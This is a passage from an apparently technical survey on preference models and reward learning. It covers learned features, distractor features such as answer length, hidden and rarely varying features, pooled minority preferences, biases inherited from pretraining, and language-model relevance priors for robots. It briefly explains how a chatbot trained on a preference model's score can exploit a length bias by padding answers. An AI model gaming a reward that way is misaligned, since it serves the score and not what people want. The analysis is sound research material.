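Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They scored predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 32 features reached 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a preference model with three billion parameters. Averaged over datasets, the features captured 67% of that model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

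The features also agree fairly well with what people say about their own choices. Some contributors to Community Alignment explained why they preferred an answer. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

This is better evidence for sparsity than the success of an L1 penalty on unnamed directions, because people can read these features. But 32 was a setting that Movva and colleagues chose because longer lists were more repetitive and predicted no better. In the version published in 2026, they report that on Community Alignment a list of 128 contained 72 distinct features, compared with 24 for the list of 32. They also tried principal components, a standard statistical method, on the same embeddings. On average only 4.9 of its 32 features had a description that passed the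 test, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder, so a short, readable list depends on finding the right features.

The method is also poorly suited to finding features that are rare but crucial. An autoencoder limited to 32 features learns the differences that most help it reconstruct the data, so it is unlikely to learn one that appears in only one pair in a thousand. Leaving that difference out would barely change the AUC either. A few features can therefore explain most choices in a dataset even if the feature people would care about most isn't among them.

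### Preferences that developers didn't want

Some of the expressed preferences would make a chatbot worse:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 points | 9% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
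| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs behind the first row and found annotators choosing answers that often contained unsafe material over answers that rightly refused toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred refusals of such requests. Developers often mix datasets like these, which gives the preference model contradictory evidence about the same feature.

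Because the method traces a preference to particular pairs, developers can correct the preference by changing those pairs. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a preference model on the corrected data. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for such models, accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and accuracy on other subjects didn't change significantly.

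The model is still a poor judge of safety because it is right less than half the time, but this is a large gain from 1,000 labels, and it came from overruling the voters. The developers already believed that refusing toxic requests is good. The method showed where the data conflicted with that belief, but it couldn't have determined which was right.

### When a distractor gets in

Community Alignment's contributors seem to have rejected answers that brought up sustainability because they were off topic. In one pair, somebody asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one answer recommends renting clothes to protect the environment. A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the contributors describe themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. A preference model trained on these comparisons could easily learn to penalise sustainability even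 in answers to questions about it.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a distractor gains weight. Chosen answers may have more of it on average. It may also vary together with a feature people care about and inherit some of that feature's predictive power, which the paper calls *leakage*. Both depend on how the data was produced, so more data from the same source doesn't remove them.

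This seems to conflict with the simulation by Milli and colleagues, in which enough orders brought the weight of every distractor to zero. The difference is that their robot could measure every relevant feature exactly. Suppose people always choose the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is the longer one 70% of the time. The preference model can't check facts perfectly, so its own estimate of which answer is more accurate is right only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. The best-fitting weights are then

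$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39 \ \text{on estimated accuracy}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.85 \ \text{on length.}$$

Nobody in this example cares about length, yet the preference model gives it more than half as much weight as accuracy, and even a billion more comparisons would not change that. The weight is correct for predicting choices, but it causes trouble when a developer trains a chatbot on the model's score, because padding an answer is much easier than making it more accurate.

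Length is the best-documented distractor in real preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for long answers. It also reports that two simple corrections that weakened the link between length and score made the preference model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer. The paper's main argument is that preference models rely on several correlated distractors at once, so suppressing one strengthens the effect of the others.

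Another remedy is to add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the distractor. A developer might pad out an existing answer and record each version as the winner equally often. In the model that Moya and colleagues analyse, a tie has no effect if the preference model already scores the two versions equally, and its effect grows with the difference in scores. Choosing the ties with the largest differences therefore reduces reliance on the distractor with fewer added pairs than choosing at random. But someone must first decide that length is a distractor, and that decision is itself a relevance prior. If it is wrong, the ties will train the model to disregard a relevant feature.

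### When the relevant feature is hidden

A preference model relies even more on substitutes when it can't observe the relevant feature at all. Tien and colleagues showed this in 2022 by hiding all information about the food from the preference model for their simulated feeding robot. The robot trained on the resulting reward succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the preference model had full information. It brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

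A robot trained on the true reward, under the same limits, still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Information about the food was therefore unnecessary for feeding someone, but the preference model needed it to learn what the choices were based on. Without it, the model put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, and some on a joint angle and two parts of the robot's movement that had no bearing on the true reward.

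A preference model can also fail when its inputs contain the raw information it needs. In another task from Tien and colleagues, a robot scratches an itch, which requires touching the right spot, moving along the skin and not pressing too hard. The preference model's inputs covered all of this, but robots trained on its reward almost never scratched successfully. Performance improved drastically once the researchers added a single input recording whether a scratch had taken place.

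When Tien and colleagues added noise to the simulated choices, some preference models that predicted 99.5% of comparisons correctly produced robots that performed worse than those from models that had less training data and predicted 98.5% correctly.

### Asking people for their reasons

If a choice is ambiguous, the obvious thing to do is ask why the person made it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison, such as "because the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the robot's behaviour into a list of numbers $h$ and the reason into another list $q$ of the same length. It then splits the behaviour into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

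$$h_\parallel = \frac{h^\top q}{\|q\|^2}\,q, \qquad h_\perp = h - h_\parallel$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $q = (1, 0)$, the two parts are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Training requires the first part to predict the choice on its own. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second part to contribute equally to both options' scores, so that nothing outside the stated reason can explain the choice. Another term keeps the first part from accounting for the whole reward.

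They tested this in simulation with two cubes, where the robot should always handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it, so colour predicted the choice as well as size did. Then they swapped the colours. These are the shares of comparisons that each preference model got right after the swap:

| What the model learned from | Picking up | Placing |
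|---|---|---|
| Choices, one task | 54% | 83% |
| Choices, both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with reasons as a separate training signal | 62% | 80% |
| Choices and reasons, with the strict version of ReCouPLe | 82% | 94% |

The third row suggests that collecting reasons isn't enough and that how training uses them matters a good deal. ReCouPLe still got 78.3% right on the picking-up task even when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. When the models learned from camera images, where colour is much more conspicuous, a model trained on choices alone got 16.7% right on that task, because it usually chose the wrong cube based on colour. ReCouPLe got 70.7% with two training tasks and 96% with four.

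A program generated both the choices and the reasons, and every reason in the cube test was true and relevant. Real reasons are messier, and Movva and colleagues could match only 60.4% of people's explanations to a feature in the pair, although their method may have caused some of the misses. The size of the gains may therefore not carry over to human teachers, but the reasons resolve the same ambiguity that affects real preference data.

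The strict version can also teach the model to ignore things a person cares about but didn't mention. If the coffee robot's owner prefers a trip because it stayed clear of the laptop, and that trip also passed further from an infant, training pushes the infant's contribution to the difference in scores towards zero, even if the owner cares about that too. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues recommend their looser version, which only encourages the stated reason to outweigh everything else, when a choice might have several reasons.

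### When a feature never varies

Reasons can't help with a feature on which the options always agree, because it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

Chatbot data has this problem even with familiar features. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the language model writes only secular answers, everyone has to choose among those, and the data don't record the disagreement.

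One study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday questions. People's preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values and between security and self-expression, two dimensions that researchers use to compare cultures. The models' answers in English were almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive ends. When a model wrote four answers to a question, at least one leaned towards traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one leaned towards security in 30%.

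Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help, but asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods learned these preferences much better from such answers than from those of 21 different models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can express the missing values but don't by default.

The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons between answers from a model told to vary the values in them. That instruction probably contributed to sustainability becoming a distractor in the dataset. A model told to vary its values will bring up the environment when somebody asks about clothes, and people will mark that answer down. Varying a feature lets people express a preference about it, but that preference may hold only for the situations in which the feature varied. It would be safer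 to vary a feature in situations where it is at stake, but that requires some idea of when it matters.

This approach also reaches only the values that the language model thinks of when asked for diversity.

### When a minority's concern disappears

Even when a feature varies and people react to it, pooling their choices can reverse the result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. For poorer students, that information may determine whether they can afford to go.

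Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one point of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20%, who are poorer students, gain 50. Mentioning it adds $0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 1 = 9.2$ points on average. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer with the grant wins only 20% of the time, and the grant's weight in the preference model is $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39. The comparison data would be the same if the poorer students gained 5,000 points instead of 50.

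Noisy choices help a little, because people are less consistent about things that matter less to them. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, well-off users pick the answer with the grant 27% of the time and poorer users almost always pick it, so it wins about 42% of comparisons. It still loses, and higher stakes for poorer users can't change that, because they already pick it almost every time.

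Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a preference model trained on pooled choices ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats another one. This well-known voting rule gives less weight to strong preferences than an average of people's utilities would. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. A preference model can therefore underweight a feature that varies constantly but is crucial to only a few people, much as it can underweight a crucial feature that seldom varies. More comparisons help with the feature that seldom varies, but not with the one that matters to few people, unless the data also record who made each choice or how much it mattered to them.

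Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving strong preferences their full weight also has dangers, because the people with the most extreme preferences aren't always the ones a developer should listen to. They propose that the preference model predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where people's judgements conflict. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some people judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary model trained on both sets of choices gave the harmful answer a higher score for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points.

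A different response is to stop pooling people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that if 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will serve the 40% badly, and someone in the minority on several such features will get a model that is wrong for them on every one. Movva and colleagues found a real case in Community Alignment, where writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, more than any other feature. They estimate that 18% of contributors nevertheless prefer paragraphs. Learning this one preference separately for each person, from up to 16 conversations, improved predictions slightly. They left political features out because a chatbot that adapts to its users' politics could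 trap them in an echo chamber.

But some disagreements reflect noise rather than different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the people who rated the harmfulness of prompts most consistently also rated them as significantly more harmful. Pooling gives their ratings no more weight than those of people who contradict themselves. Counting only the most consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. The result therefore also depends on whose answers are treated as preferences and whose as noise, which the comparisons can't settle.

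### What the model knew beforehand

Developers build most preference models by taking a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and fine-tuning it on human comparisons. The original language model acts as a prior over which features are relevant, and there is now direct evidence of what that prior contains.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading preference models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".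 The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard, and it reversed, as expected, when the question was about the worst thing ever.

The same difference is present in the original language models, before any preference training. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma, the Llama model gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did. The gap generally grew with model size.

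Christian and colleagues tested whether comparisons can remove the difference by training their own preference models with the same data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped changing after about a third of the run. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely eliminated the difference between the Llama and Gemma models. But a model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after the same number of comparisons. Another pair of models, trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 comparisons, still had a striking gap, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

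One-word answers are an artificial test, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. The result still matters because both models were trained on the same human comparisons, so the difference can't come from the people who made them. A hundred thousand comparisons is also a lot of data for correcting one broad difference between two models, and much more than anyone will collect about most individual features.

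For features that never vary in the comparisons, a preference model built on a language model probably also inherits something close to the language model's evaluation, rather than leaving their weights at zero. The comparisons give little reason to change it. If the language model was trained on text that treats scalding an infant as terrible, the preference model may penalise it without having seen a comparison that involves it. The preference model's scores for these features may therefore depend mostly on the language model's starting point, whether or not that starting point is right.

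## Noticing and adding a feature that was left off the list

Unlike a neural preference model, which can respond to features nobody named, a robot with a fixed list of features can't respond to one that was left off, however much data it gets. It may still be able to tell that something is missing, because its features won't explain some of what its owner does.

### When the owner's choices stop making sense

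In the noisily rational model, $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks good trips. Most methods fix it in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate it together with the weights and treat a low value as a sign that the list is incomplete. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use the same test to decide when a robot should ask for a new feature. The robot holds a belief $b$ over every combination of $w$ and $\beta$. When the owner demonstrates a trip $\xi_H$, or produces one by correcting the robot, the belief becomes

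$$b'(w, \beta) \propto P(\xi_H \mid w, \beta)\,b(w, \beta)$$

where the likelihood is the noisily rational formula. If the resulting estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that its features can't explain what she did. The weights need a fixed overall size for this to work, since doubling them and halving $\beta$ leaves every prediction unchanged.

In one example, the owner can choose a path of one, two or three metres, and she orders the two-metre path because only that one avoids the laptop. If the robot's list contains only path length, the middle path has probability $1/(1 + e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta})$ whether the weight is +1 or −1. That is 33% at $\beta = 0$ and 12% at $\beta = 2$, so after three such orders the odds favour $\beta = 0$ over $\beta = 2$ by about 23 to one. If she had ordered the shortest path instead, its probability at $\beta = 2$ would have been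 87%, and the estimate of $\beta$ would have risen.

The 2020 paper shows the same pattern on a robot arm whose feature list contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of keeping a cup near the table produced a high $\beta$ and the right weights. A real person's noisier demonstration also produced the right weights, with a somewhat lower $\beta$. When a perfect demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which wasn't on the list, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$.

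For physical corrections, the robot needs an answer while it is still moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the owner's push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is how much people mind the effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and only the downward part of a push affects it. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways wastes little effort, so the difference in the denominator is only 1. For a push of 3 down and 4 sideways, the difference is 16, so the estimate is a sixteenth as large. In that case the owner was probably trying to change something other than height.

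When somebody pushed the arm to keep a mug upright, a robot with a fixed $\beta$ misread the pushes as being about height and began to oscillate. The robot that estimated $\beta$ mostly ignored the pushes, which kept it from learning something false but left the mug tilted.

A low $\beta$ doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because a careless owner also produces one. A feature can also be missing when $\beta$ isn't low. Suppose the robot's list includes the curvature of the path, and the two-metre path happens to be the most curved. The robot can then explain the order as a preference for curved paths, and it won't detect that the laptop matters. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this mistake becomes more likely as the list can express more, and that the only remedy is much more human input, until no set of weights fits all of it. Erring on the side of extra features therefore not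 only requires more data but can also hide the absence of a feature that matters.

### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot detects that a feature is missing, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* has the owner teach that feature separately, rather than give more demonstrations for learning a reward from the raw description of the scene. She gives *feature traces*, short movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, she places the robot's arm directly above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

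A neural network $\phi$ learns the feature from the order of the states along each trace. The probability that an earlier state ranks above a later one follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature's value in place of the reward. Every pair of states on a trace is a comparison, so a trace of average length in the experiments (39 states) gives 741 comparisons. Training also pushes all the starting states towards one shared value and all the end states towards another. Ten traces take perhaps a few minutes to provide and give about 7,500 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates the weight using the correction it couldn't explain earlier.

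Bobu and colleagues compared this with a method that learned a neural network reward from full demonstrations, given the same known features. With one feature missing in each of three tasks, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's, though a study this small could easily miss a real gap. Rewards built on these novices' features still beat rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot.

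The researchers told participants which feature to teach, but an owner who grabs the arm because something feels wrong may not know what to demonstrate. The researchers also concede that a feature as abstract as comfort might be too hard to teach this way. In the extended version that Bobu and colleagues published in 2022, the results were less clear for novices than for experts when people taught every feature from scratch.

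The robot must also be able to sense whatever the feature depends on, but irrelevant inputs made training harder. Learning from the arm's positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because the two were correlated, so the researchers used only one or the other for each feature.

### Checking the first order

Milli and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't involve estimating $\beta$. It uses a *maximum-likelihood* learner, which picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable and has no prior. After one order, such a learner should almost always agree with it. If any weights at all make the ordered action the best one, scaling those weights up pushes its probability above one half, so the most probable weights must favour it too. (The weights need a size limit, or they would grow for ever.)

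The robot starts by obeying a fixed number of orders. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it ever received. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

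The test works even when a robot doesn't know how careless its owner is, because a maximum-likelihood learner takes the same actions whatever level of noise it assumes. It is unreliable for a learner with a relevance prior, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order, so disagreement might reflect the prior rather than a missing feature. A designer could avoid this problem by running a second learner, without a prior, just for the test.

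The test's sensitivity depends on how many options there are. In the simulation, each order picks one of ten actions, so the robot can explain an order only if it can find weights under which that action beats the other nine. A robot with nine randomly drawn features has nine weights to adjust, which is enough to meet those nine conditions for any order, so the test will never reveal that a tenth feature is missing. A robot with only one feature can explain just the actions with the highest and lowest values of it, and would fail about eight times out of ten if the owner ignored that feature. A mug can take thousands of paths across a room, so the test should be more sensitive there. But the test can't identify the missing feature, and a robot that fails it can only follow orders.

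### Listed features that the teaching neglected

A feature can be on the list and still be almost as good as missing, if the owner was too busy with the mug to attend to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for such features in the spread of the demonstrations. For $n$ demonstrations, the robot computes each feature's variance:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\phi_i(\xi_j) - \bar\phi_i\right)^2$$

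If five trips pass the laptop at 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 centimetres, the variance is 0.5, and the owner was evidently controlling the distance. If they pass at 10, 30, 35, 55 and 70, the variance is about 540.

Since what counts as a large variance differs from feature to feature, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features. This shows how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't. The robot then scores each possible set $H$ of neglected features:

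$$P(H \mid \sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_k^2) \propto P(H)\prod_{i} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{neglected if } i \in H,\ \text{attended to if not})$$

It takes the most probable set, tells the owner which features it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

Distance to the fork will also vary widely, because nobody is controlling that either. Indifference and distraction look the same in the demonstrations, so without other information the robot would ask about the fork, the bowl and the apple as readily as about the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore first have GPT-5.2 judge whether each feature is relevant to the task, and drop those it rejects. This also reduces the number of possible feature sets, from 256 for eight features to 16 for four.

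The filter could reject features that matter. The prompt tells the model to accept a feature only if ignoring it would "commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and to reject unclear cases. An infant who seldom crosses the robot's path could easily fail that standard.

In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more on request. When one feature was neglected, the robot recovered the reward better by asking about features the variance test picked than by asking about random ones, and nearly as well as when it asked about the feature that was actually neglected. With two neglected features, the advantage remained but varied considerably between pairs of features.

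Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. They knew all four objectives. Before each set of three demonstrations, the robot named the neglected feature, performed the task badly for them to watch, or gave no guidance. On a scale where the full range of possible trips spans one point, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.016 after a bad performance and by 0.018 with no guidance.

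Most of that difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature in its explanation, the robot could assume that people had attended to that feature, and give the new demonstrations more weight on it and less on the others. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Explanations still changed what people did. Participants who received one mostly reported focusing on the named feature, whereas those who had only watched the robot's mistakes often guessed the wrong feature.

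The explanation in this study always named the right feature, so the study tested how people were asked, but not the variance test. People did not find explanations significantly less work. Five preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. A follow-up by Merker and colleagues replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trips, guided by a prior built from the same diagnosis.

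### Corrections in words

A robot's owner who shouts "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" has named the missing feature, which no push or demonstration can do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses the language model GPT-4o to edit the feature list after such a remark. The model first checks whether the current list covers the complaint and, if not, proposes a new feature and writes the code to measure it. Next, it infers the broader intention and widens features to match, so that "distance to the laptop" becomes "distance to electronic devices". Finally, it removes whatever seems irrelevant from the list. Demonstrations then determine each feature's weight.

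The researchers compared FLEX with three simpler systems in a small grid world, using a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best:

| System | List needs an addition | List needs a broader feature | List needs a removal | List needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from an exhaustive list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
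| Rewrites the list in a single step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Broadening the list seems to matter most here, since all three simpler systems did poorly when the list was missing a feature. In a simulated arm task with five corrections in a row and new objects after each, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

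Twelve people also typed corrections in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences than they rated the system that only adds features. Compared with the system that only removes features, FLEX scored significantly higher only on understanding intent. But the researchers had assigned everyone a sensible preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which the language model can't infer from common sense.

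Removing features from the list is the most worrying step. A remark about a laptop contains no evidence about infants, yet it prompts the language model to reconsider every feature. If the model removes distance to the infant because no infant is in the room, that feature's weight returns to zero until somebody complains.

### Learning features from what people find similar

People can't always name what matters to them, but they can usually say which things seem alike. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a person watches three trips and picks the two most similar. A neural network turns each trip into a short list of numbers $\phi(\xi)$, and training brings the similar trips $A$ and $P$ closer together than $A$ and the odd one out, $N$, by reducing

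$$\max\left(\|\phi(A)-\phi(P)\|^2 - \|\phi(A)-\phi(N)\|^2 + \alpha,\ 0\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin. The numbers then serve as features for learning any particular person's reward. The advantage over asking for preferences is that an owner with an empty mug may be indifferent to the laptop today, but still notice that one trip went over it and two didn't.

In a simulated arm task whose raw description had 2,037 numbers, features learned from 1,000 of these questions predicted people's rewards better than features learned from preferences or without human input, but 100 questions weren't enough. Ten people then answered 100 questions each, and the resulting features had about half the error of random ones. The features worked almost as well for a person whose answers were left out of training. However, participants had again heard beforehand which two features were of interest, and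 some struggled to judge similarity when trips differed on both.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, apply the idea to moral judgement. Their learner predicts the rating of a new action from the ratings of similar ones. Suppose it knows that stealing candy scores −2 and stealing a wallet −3, with a similarity of 0.6 between them. If it gives stealing medicine a similarity of 0.8 to each, their formula predicts

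$$\frac{0.8 \times (-2-3)}{1 + 0.6} = -2.5$$

If it thinks the similarity is only 0.2, the prediction is about −0.6, and it may have to steal some medicine to find out.

People rated 50 actions, and 20 language and embedding models provided measures of how similar the actions were. The learner practised on 25 of the actions and was then tested on the other 25. The closer a model's similarity measures were to people's, the fewer harmful actions the learner took while practising and the better it did on the new ones. This held for nine of ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where the benefit for new actions wasn't significant, perhaps because how difficult an action is varies from person to person. In a simulation, a learner whose similarity measures were too far from the human ones did worse than one that used none.

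One measure of similarity is unlikely to suit every purpose. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's work showing that human judgements of similarity depend on context and can be asymmetric. A later remedy stretches or shrinks each dimension to fit the context, but this requires knowing which dimensions matter. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compares embedding models with people's judgements about text, images and mixtures of the two, and finds that agreement depends on the type of task as well as the model. A model that matches people's judgements on short descriptions of moral choices may therefore match them poorly on kitchen scenes.

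### A feature that was never at stake

These methods all rely on how people behave or respond, so they can't detect a feature that was never at stake. If no infant has ever been near the robot, its owner's choices fit the other features perfectly well. The estimate of $\beta$ stays high, the robot agrees with every first order, and nobody has a reason to complain. An infant also can't account for a difference among three trips if none of them includes one.

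The variance test may even give false reassurance, because a feature that never changes has zero variance, which would normally count as a sign of careful attention. Merker and colleagues mention constant and rare features as a cause of poor teaching, but their test is designed to detect features that vary too much.

When an infant finally appears, a robot that pools its corrections may not detect the missing feature, because one baffling correction among a thousand ordinary ones would barely change its estimate of $\beta$. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* estimates $\beta$ separately for each correction, so a single hard shove could be enough to make the robot ask what it is missing. By then, however, the coffee is already close to the infant. For the robot to find out earlier, somebody would have to stage the situation, perhaps with a doll on the floor, or tell the robot about infants.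 Either requires a person or system that already suspects that infants matter.

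## Using a language model's judgement of relevance as the prior

A robot that has never encountered an infant can't learn from its owner's behaviour that infants matter. But language models are trained on a lot of text about infants, so researchers have begun to ask them which features matter and build the answers into a prior. Their methods differ mainly in how easily data can correct a wrong answer.

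### Judging a feature by its name

*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the idea. Choi and colleagues point out that anyone can tell that a link between the length of people's commutes and their favourite colours is probably a coincidence, even if it appears in the data. They give GPT-3 a description of a prediction task and the name and description of one variable, then ask whether the variable would help with the prediction. If the probability of a yes is too low, they delete the variable. In one test, they mixed the columns of pairs of unrelated datasets, such as house prices and wine quality, and used GPT-3 to pick out the columns relevant to the task. It sorted three of the four mixtures perfectly. In the fourth, it kept a few columns about people's incomes and backgrounds as relevant to breast cancer, which Choi and colleagues consider reasonable.

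Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, had a language model select features in three ways: scoring each one from 0 to 1, ranking the whole list, or picking them one at a time. Predictors that used only GPT-4's top 30% of features did about as well as predictors that used features chosen from the data by the lasso. Jeong and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because two datasets with the same column names can contain completely different patterns. They also suggest asking a language model which features to collect. For a robot, that would mean asking before anyone writes the feature list, when the answer can still prevent a missing feature.

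Selecting features like this leaves no way back, since a deleted feature has a weight of zero whatever the data later show.

### Letting the data decide how far to trust the ratings

In *LLM Sparsity Prior*, Skinner and colleagues use the language model's judgement to set the prior probabilities in a spike-and-slab prior, so a low rating makes a feature unlikely to matter without ruling it out. The language model rates each of $d$ features from 1 to 5. A feature with rating $w_j$ then has a prior probability of relevance of

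$$\theta_j = s\,\frac{w_j^{\eta}}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k^{\eta}}$$

The number $s$ is the average of these probabilities, so the ratings can't change how many features the prior expects to matter, only which ones. The exponent $\eta$ controls how much the ratings count. Suppose 20 of 1,000 features get a rating of 5, the rest get a 1, and $s$ is 2%:

| $\eta$ | Prior probability with a rating of 5 | Prior probability with a rating of 1 |
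|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 34% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.03% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.00001% |

Skinner and colleagues infer $\eta$ from which features turn out to matter in the data. They give $\eta = 0$ a prior probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over ten positive values. In the example, a feature rated 5 is 49 times as likely to be relevant under $\eta = 5$ as under $\eta = 0$, and a feature rated 1 is 63 times less likely. If the ratings are unrelated to the features that the data support, the posterior moves to $\eta = 0$, where every feature has the same prior probability and the ratings have no effect.

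They tested this in their simulation with 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered, using artificial ratings of varying quality. On their scale, random ratings have a quality of about 0.5 and perfect ones 1. With random ratings, the total error in the weights stayed within 0.1 of the error without ratings, which was about 30 when the learner had 100 observations. With ratings of quality 0.9, the error fell to about a quarter of that.

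An earlier method called LLM-Lasso is much less forgiving. It gives each feature its own L1 penalty, $\lambda w_j^{-\eta}$, and picks $\eta$ by cross-validation, which means trying each value on data held back from training. Cross-validation is supposed to return to the ordinary lasso when the ratings are useless, but mediocre ratings seem to mislead it. With qualities of 0.7 or lower, its error reached as much as 1.64 times that of the ordinary lasso. At a quality of 0.7 with 100 observations, the methods included features at these average rates:

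| Method | Relevant feature with a rating of 1 | Relevant feature with a rating of 5 | Distractor with a rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso without advice | 90% | 90% | 7% |
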